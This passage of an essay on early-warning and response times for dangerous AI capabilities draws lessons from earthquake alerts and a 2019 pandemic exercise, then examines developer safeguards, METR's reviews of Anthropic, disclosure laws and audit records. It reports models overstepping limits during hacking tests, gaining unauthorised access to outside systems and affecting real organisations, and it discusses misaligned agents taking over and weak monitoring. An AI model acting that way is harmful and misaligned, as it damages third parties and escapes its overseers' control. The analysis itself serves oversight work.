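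Surveys like these depend on what people remember about a few tense seconds, and some of those who stayed still might have moved if they had expected worse shaking. But the second survey gave much the same results as the first. The evidence is better for automatic responses, such as braking trains, which don't require anyone to read the alert. Nakayachi's review of the field, *Behavioral Science of Earthquake Early Warnings*, found significant evidence that warnings are useful for technical applications, but few reports on how well they help people protect themselves.

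### The pandemic exercise of August 2019

Organisations can freeze too, and drills are meant to show where. From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a pandemic exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new strain of influenza spread from China to Chicago and then across the country, and forecasters expected it to kill 586,000 Americans.

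HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) contains few timings, but it identifies several points where the response would stall:

- **Money.** HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as anyone identified the new strain. It did not have the money, and emergency funding from Congress could take "upwards of two months" to arrive.
- **Answers.** On the first day, New England states asked for help with how to run hospitals that could no longer give everyone normal care. They had received no answer when the exercise ended.
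- **Paperwork.** Federal officials agreed verbally that states could redirect certain grants to the emergency. They didn't put it in writing, and without written approval the states could not spend the money.
- **Computer systems.** HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used separate systems, so staff had to copy requests from one to the other by hand.

One delay could also cause another. The CDC advised states to postpone opening schools by six weeks, which Chicago's health department estimated would cost the city about $40 million a week. States were less likely to follow the advice until they heard that emergency funding had been approved. A planner who timed the school closures and the funding separately would have missed the effect of one on the other.

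Some of the problems came from the exercise itself. For example, the CDC did not use all the systems it normally uses to share information. The two-month figure for funding came from earlier emergencies, because a four-day drill could not measure how long Congress takes to act.

Less than six months later, a real pandemic showed how much difference the exercise had made. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October 2019, and the final version came out in January 2020. Several officials later told Senate investigators that the findings had come too late to use. Rick Bright, who had run the federal agency that develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies, replied that much of the material had circulated in drafts and that many people had ignored it or failed to act on it.

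Both accounts come from *Historically Unprepared* (2022), by the majority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC). The staff were Democrats investigating a Republican administration, so their judgements about blame need some caution, but others can check the dates.

| Event | Date | Days after the first confirmed US case |
|---|---|---|
| CDC learns of the new virus | 30 December 2019 | −22 |
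| First confirmed US case | 21 January 2020 | 0 |
| White House asks Congress for emergency money | 24 February | 34 |
| First broad attempt to slow the spread nationwide | 16 March | 55 |
| First large federal contracts for masks and other protective equipment | 21 March | 60 |
| Deliveries under those contracts begin | May | At least 101 |

Very little had been fixed by early 2020. HHS's two emergency funds were nearly empty in January. The national stockpile held 12.5 million N95 respirators, many of them expired, but the CDC had estimated that health workers would need at least 1.7 billion in a pandemic. Exercise participants had been unsure whether HHS or FEMA was in charge. FEMA issued a revised draft of the joint pandemic plan on 13 March with HHS in the lead, but five days later the president told FEMA to take over.

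The exercise also skipped the period in which the real response lost most of its time. Its scenario began 47 days after the first American case, and by then HHS had already declared an emergency. In 2020, day 47 was 8 March, more than a week before the first broad attempt to slow the spread. The exercise's warning about Congress was too pessimistic, because Congress approved the first emergency money less than two weeks after the request. The longer delay was before the request, which came 34 days after the first case.

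A drill for an AI developer should begin with the first ambiguous test result, when staff still disagree about whether there is an emergency.

### How long AI responses have taken

The best-documented response by an AI developer is Anthropic's move to its ASL-3 safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic first described these safeguards in September 2023 and switched them on with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 20 months later. Measured from October 2024, when Anthropic revised its policy, the move took about seven months.

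Neither figure measures how long the work took. For most of that time, Anthropic had no model that needed the safeguards, so it may not have hurried. It also wrote the standard it had to meet. A developer that writes its own standard can shorten its response time by setting a lower one, so an outsider comparing response times has to check that the safeguards were the same.

In the most recent case, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic, the company he runs, had decided to delay its next model. According to details quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights,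 and no incident had prompted the decision. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would barely set it back. Outsiders could settle this by comparing the new schedule with Anthropic's schedule before the decision.

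A delay gives a company time to work on safeguards, but it may postpone the danger by less than the length of the delay. Lifland (2026) works at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would put back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the pause, so the company can make up most of the lost progress afterwards. Lifland thought the model's estimate was slightly too low.

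The 14-day wait could achieve more because it would apply to every new model. Amodei has also proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

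These are medians from Lifland's post, and he describes the uncertainty as high. They also depend on companies keeping up the waits for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

The six weeks give Anthropic time to improve its security before its next model exists and could be stolen. But if the danger is that AI with certain abilities exists at all, the company has gained only two or three days.

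### What fits into a month, six months or a year

Government responses have their own timetables. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would have started in about June 2028.

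The table compares these periods with three possible lead times.

| Response | Time | Basis for the figure | Fits in 1 month? | Fits in 6 months? | Fits in 1 year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Days** | | | | | |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | 14 days | Anthropic's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days | Executive order | Barely | Yes | Yes |
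| **Months** | | | | | |
| Delay to pretraining for security and alignment work | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic's decision | No | Yes, unless extended | Yes, unless extended |
| Longer wait before using a new model | 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal | No | Yes | Yes |
| ASL-3 safeguards, from the revised policy | About 7 months | Dated record | No | No | Yes |
| **Years** | | | | | |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months after passage | Draft bill | No | No | No |
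| ASL-3 safeguards, from the first description | 20 months | Dated record | No | No | No |

Only the two ASL-3 rows record how long a developer took to put safeguards in place. The other rows list periods that somebody chose, which may be too short for the work. For example, the government would get at most thirty days with a model, and nobody has shown that its testers could find the important dangers in that time. If they reported a serious flaw on day 28, the company would have to fix it in two days or postpone the release.

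The actions that can be completed within a month are all ways of waiting or checking. Building new safeguards seems to take much longer, and none of the three successful AI warnings gave close to seven months' notice. For two of them, a 90-day wait would have lasted longer than the notice given.

The slowest responses may be the most important. RAND, a research institute, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would require much more investment over the coming years. Alignment may also take years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that a group of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. If he is right on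 both points, the usable lead time for alignment work was negative by a year or more. Lifland thinks even that is too optimistic, and that it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small.

### Safeguards prepared in advance

These response times would matter much less if developers built their safeguards before any test showed warning signs. They would then only need to switch the safeguards on, which might take a day. On this view, long lead times are unnecessary, and an outsider who adds up months of security work is counting work that a sensible company has already done.

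Anthropic's experience supports this argument. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in place 87 days after warning that the model might need them. If it had started preparing the safeguards only after the warning and had needed seven months, it would have finished in late September, about four months after the release. The COVID-19 vaccine programme is another example. The Senate investigators, who criticised most of the federal response, praised the programme's record speed and noted that it built on years of earlier research.

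But preparations go out of date, as the expired respirators did. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to one model may fail on a more capable one, or against a trick that users discover later. Preparations can also be for the wrong danger. American pandemic plans focused on influenza, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse by customers did nothing to stop its own models from breaking into Hugging Face. A company may also hesitate to switch on a safeguard that annoys paying customers, and the time it spends deciding adds to the response time.

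A developer that says it is ready could demonstrate this in an unannounced drill. For example, the company's leaders could agree to a drill some time this year, and a referee could then slip a worrying biology result into the ordinary queue of test reports.

| Step | Can begin after | Time in the plan | Time in the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders decide to act | The flag | 1 day | 6 days |
| Engineers switch on a stricter filter | The decision | 1 day | 1 day |
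| Outside testers try to get past the filter | The filter is on | 14 days | 14 days |
| Engineers fix the flaws and the testers try again | The first round of testing | Not planned | 24 days |
| Staff move the weights to more secure servers | The decision | 10 days | 31 days |

The company expected to finish in 1 + 1 + 14 = 16 days, but the filter took 6 + 1 + 14 + 24 = 45 days. Staff moved the weights in the meantime and finished on day 37, so the response time is 45 days. With a lead time of one month, the safeguards would be about two weeks late.

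Timing each step also shows what to improve. Moving the weights took three times as long as planned, but doing it faster would not shorten the response, because the filter would still not be ready until day 45. A faster decision would bring every later step forward. The company could authorize one named person to switch on the filter without a meeting, or have it switch on automatically when a score passes the alert threshold, unless somebody overrides it. Engineers had switched the filter on by day 7, so a company that stopped counting there would have reported a response time of a week instead of 45 days.

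The developer should set the pass mark for the filter before the drill, and repeat the test whenever it trains a much more capable model. It should also run the filter on real customers' requests for a few days, since it may soon turn off a safeguard that blocks too much legitimate work. The referee should check that the drills cover theft and models acting on their own, as well as misuse by customers.

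Finally, someone has to fix the problems a drill reveals. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, recommended that HHS set up a department-wide programme for learning from its exercises and emergencies. By January 2026, six years after the final report on Crimson Contagion, HHS had written the procedures but had not yet shown GAO an example of their use. An AI developer could avoid a similar delay by assigning someone to fix each problem by a deadline, then repeating the failed steps in a second drill. An outsider could tell whether the developer's response had become faster from the dates of the two drills and the time each step took.

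## What outsiders are allowed to see

All the checks described so far need dates, and developers keep most of those dates in internal records. Scoring a warning requires five dates, from the day the capability becomes measurable to the day the response is complete. Outsiders get evidence about these dates in seven ways.

| Route | Dates it can establish | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
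| System cards and risk reports | The public flag, and sometimes when safeguards went live | When staff ran each test and first suspected a problem |
| Invited testing before release | When the outsiders ran their test | What earlier versions of the model could do |
| Outside review of unredacted reports | The internal flag, and sometimes the test and the response | Anything the developer left out of the report |
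| Government testing | When officials ran their test | Often the results |
| Legal disclosure | The release, the assessment published with it, and some incidents | The dates of tests and internal flags |
| Whistleblowers | Potentially all five | Whatever the whistleblower didn't see |
| Tests on released models | When the public got the capability | Unreleased models |

An outside test can establish only the latest date by which a model gained a capability. A model that passes on 1 June had the capability by then, but it may have had it since February.

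### Published reports

A system card normally comes out with the model but can come later, so the public may not learn of a flag until the capability is already on sale. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch it had not published a card because the release was experimental, but people outside the company were already using the model. The same model set off Google's hacking alert, and outsiders still don't know the date that happened.

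Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered models as of 15 July. If an unreleased model had gained a dangerous ability on 16 July, the next scheduled report might not have appeared until 14 February 2027, 213 days later. That is longer than the notice given by any of the three successful AI warnings.

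The policy's faster rule requires an analysis within 30 days when an internal model poses significantly greater risks. This helps only in part, because the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the risks are greater, so a slow decision postpones the deadline.

Developers can be wrong about their safeguards, too. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. An outsider who had relied on the company's date for completing its response would have had to correct that date months later.

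### Tests by invitation and by governments

METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. In its June summary, METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in its tests, and that the tests could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had shared a little extra evidence suggesting that progress was roughly on trend. Tests this easy for a model can show that it has gained a capability, but not that it is still safely below a danger threshold.

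Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a general section on independent external safety testing, and further sections on it in the assessments of biological and other such weapons, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. Each section is about a page long. The assessment of how much AI is speeding up Google's own research has no section under that heading, although outsiders depend on company data more for this danger than for any other. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google named the UK AI Security Institute and the companies Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside testers. An auditor would also need to know which version each tester had, for how many days, and whether the safeguards were off.

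Governments can sometimes get better access than the public. When the UK institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on this behaviour on 4 August. To measure lead time, outsiders would also need the date and result of each hacking test.

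The United States has disclosed much less. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its voluntary framework for testing models before release. Unless that changes, outsiders can't use the framework to establish any of the five dates.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has read far more of Anthropic's internal evidence than the public has. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that, as of July, misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training.

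They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for early warning, because Anthropic might not notice when its models become capable enough to be dangerous.

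Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future.

METR was already working on a much deeper study. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

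Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The study lasted 78 days, the same as the lead time of OpenAI's hacking warning, so an audit this thorough would often finish too late to check a warning before the danger arrived.

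In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which appears to be the doubling in the pace of AI progress described in the company's policy.

The public report put the speed-up that AI had brought to Anthropic's research at less than twofold, without indicating how close this was to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the overall speed-up exceeded two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied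 a speed-up of 1.97. METR's review came out 113 days after the date the report covered.

Anthropic had also revised that threshold on 8 July, a week before the coverage date, after an earlier revision in April. Under the new wording, AI that makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be doesn't cross the threshold if other factors keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture acceleration that is likely to continue. The new wording may be better, but it rules out one way of crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the July change, so readers could at least see that the definition had changed. An auditor would want to score the July models under both the old and new wording.

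METR could not publish much of what it had learned about the pace of research. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider needs several of these to calculate lead time. Algorithmic progress is half of the growth rate used to convert a safety buffer into months, and the forecasts could show how much warning Anthropic expected to have. Even full access would leave doubts. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

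The study had other limitations. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

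METR's earlier review shows that a developer can reach the right conclusion from poor evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It relied partly on a staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but later tests of the model persuaded it that the risk was very low. It recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier signs of progress.

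Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts METR had requested found a set that an earlier search had missed. It contained an incident from January, about seven months earlier, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a hacking test. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

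### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic's policy did not require it to accept these reviews. Under version 3.4, a full external review is compulsory only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust judge that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. (The trust is a body set up to oversee the company's public mission.)

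The first condition is circular, because Anthropic can avoid a compulsory review by concluding that its model is below the threshold, and that conclusion is what an outsider would most want to check. METR's doubts about the July models show that this could matter in practice. There is partial protection, because the trust can request a review at any time and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object.

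When the full process does apply, its terms are fairly strong. Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, cutting only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, which is probably enough time to review a report but not to repeat METR's 11-week study. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish whatever they like, including criticism of the company. These terms do not give Anthropic the veto it had over METR's October review.

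Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without checking whether a warning came too late.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. If they materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which gives outsiders a partial record of changes to danger thresholds.

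The law has shorter deadlines for serious incidents, which developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a test score above a danger threshold isn't by itself an incident, so a developer can comply without disclosing when it ran the test or flagged the result.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have helped auditors more, because it would have required developers to keep records of their tests and results that were detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Later amendments replaced much of the bill with wording close to California's and seem to have dropped this requirement.

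The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for more than the forecasts discussed earlier. They must normally give the AI Office a report on a model by the time they put it on the European market, though they can sometimes take up to 15 more business days. The report must explain how they tested the model and elicited its abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories must usually have independent evaluators test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The AI Office can learn much more than the public this way. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and test models itself.

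Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps these rules leave. If employees who work on the most serious risks report a danger, SB 53 protects them from retaliation. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI later released them from the agreements.

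A whistleblower may know exactly when staff ran a test and how long a manager took to act on the result. But people rarely take the risk of whistleblowing to report a warning that worked, so their evidence can reveal a failure but not how often failures happen.

### Testing models after release

Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's invitation. If the weights are public, researchers can also retrain the model and repeat the test years later with better elicitation. Models available only through a company's service are harder to test, because safeguards may block dangerous questions and the company can change or withdraw the model.

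Outsiders' tests can't show when an ability first appeared during training unless the developer releases checkpoints. Some research projects, such as EleutherAI's Pythia, have published checkpoints from throughout training. The leading developers don't do this for their most capable models, so outsiders usually know when the public got an ability but not when the developer could first have detected it.

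### Declaring what the tests assume

An auditor who had all the evaluation scores would still need to know what the developer thought they proved. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications.

Three of these assumptions concern existing models: that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real tasks, and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own.

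To get early warning, developers look for precursor abilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if a model can't become dangerous without the precursor, and if enough time and computing power separate the two for a test to catch the precursor first. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously. Both abilities might result from the same underlying change and appear together, or a model might go from having few precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale.

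An auditor could ask the developer to state each assumption in a form that later evidence could contradict. The statements in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Statement by the developer | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The precursor comes first | No model will complete the full hacking test before it passes the test of individual skills | A checkpoint that completes the full test but fails the skills test |
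| The gap is wide enough | At least two scheduled tests will fall between the alert and danger thresholds | Dates showing that only one did |
| Elicitation is adequate | No outside team will raise the score by more than 10 points within six months | An outside team's higher score |
| The developer tracks everything that improves its models | Known changes will predict each new score to within 5 points | A jump that nobody can explain |

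An auditor could check the first two statements during training, before anyone outside the company has the model. A failure would also show which part of the warning system to repair. If the precursor came too late, for example, testing more often would not help.

Barnett and Thiergart would go further and have regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They think several assumptions can't be justified today, so applying this rule strictly would stop much of the work on the most capable models. Whether that is desirable depends on how large the danger is and whether developers elsewhere would stop too. A regulator that rejects a halt could still require the declarations, which would make failed assumptions much easier to identify.

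### The minimum record

An auditor could check a developer's warning times with much less information than METR had. The record would need five kinds of entry:

- the score on every test, with an automatic time stamp
- the date of each checkpoint, with the checkpoint itself kept for retesting
- the elicitation effort, including the tools, the number of attempts and the staff hours
- every change to a threshold, with the old value and the reason
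- every internal flag and decision, including decisions not to raise a flag, and the date when the resulting work was complete

Here is part of an invented record for a hacking test.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 4 May | Staff save checkpoint A |
| 7 May | A scores 46 percent with one attempt per task; the alert threshold is 50 percent |
| 21 May | Managers raise the alert threshold to 60 percent because they think the tasks are too easy |
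| 2 June | Checkpoint B scores 57 percent with ten attempts per task; no flag |
| 30 June | Checkpoint C scores 66 percent |
| 3 July | Managers raise the flag |
| 10 August | A stricter filter is working |

If the company published only the last two dates, outsiders would see a response time of 38 days and nothing suspicious. From the log of threshold changes, the auditor learns that checkpoint B would have passed the original threshold on 2 June, 31 days before the flag. She also notices that staff gave checkpoint A only one attempt per task. When she retests it with ten, it scores 53 percent, which is enough to pass the original threshold. The capability was therefore measurable on 4 May, 60 days before the flag.

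The managers may have been right that the tasks were too easy. The auditor can examine their reason and report the delay under both thresholds, so readers can see how much the change affects it.

The testing software should record the scores automatically. The company should regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of the whole record with an outside body, as in the sealed-forecast scheme, so that nobody could alter old entries unnoticed. The record would still be only as reliable as the tests, so a blind checkpoint test would be useful alongside it.

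### Letting a cleared reviewer read it

Developers have good reasons not to publish such a record. The dated scores could show competitors which training methods work, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's November assessment. People who want AI development to slow down should take that reason seriously, even though it also suits Anthropic commercially. Notes on elicitation might also help someone misuse the model.

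But these arguments against publishing the record don't apply to showing it to a trustworthy reviewer. Anthropic already shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Six outside reviewers would add at most 3 percent to that number, and they could work on the company's premises, using its equipment, as METR's staff did.

The reviewer could then publish the lead time, the response time, the numbers of misses and false alarms, and whether any threshold had changed. A competitor would learn very little about how the company trains its models from a statement that safeguards were ready 12 days after the danger arrived. If an exact number was sensitive, the reviewer could publish a range.

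Parts of this have precedents. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report on sabotage by its models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

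A cleared reviewer would need firmer rights than METR has had. The developer could ask for cuts to protect secrets, but it should not be able to veto the findings, drop a check halfway through or end the reviewer's access because it disliked the results. The reviewer should also be free to say when a cut has removed evidence for a conclusion, as METR was in its November work. To reduce conflicts of interest, a public body could choose and pay the reviewers and bar them from taking jobs at the company for a year or two afterwards.

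The developer and the reviewer would still sometimes disagree about secrecy. The developer might argue that publishing even the length of a delay would help an attacker, while the reviewer thought the public needed to know it. A security-cleared official could decide within, say, 14 days, and publish that there had been a dispute. If the official sided with the developer, the reviewer would still give the full findings to the regulator and set a date for reconsidering publication.
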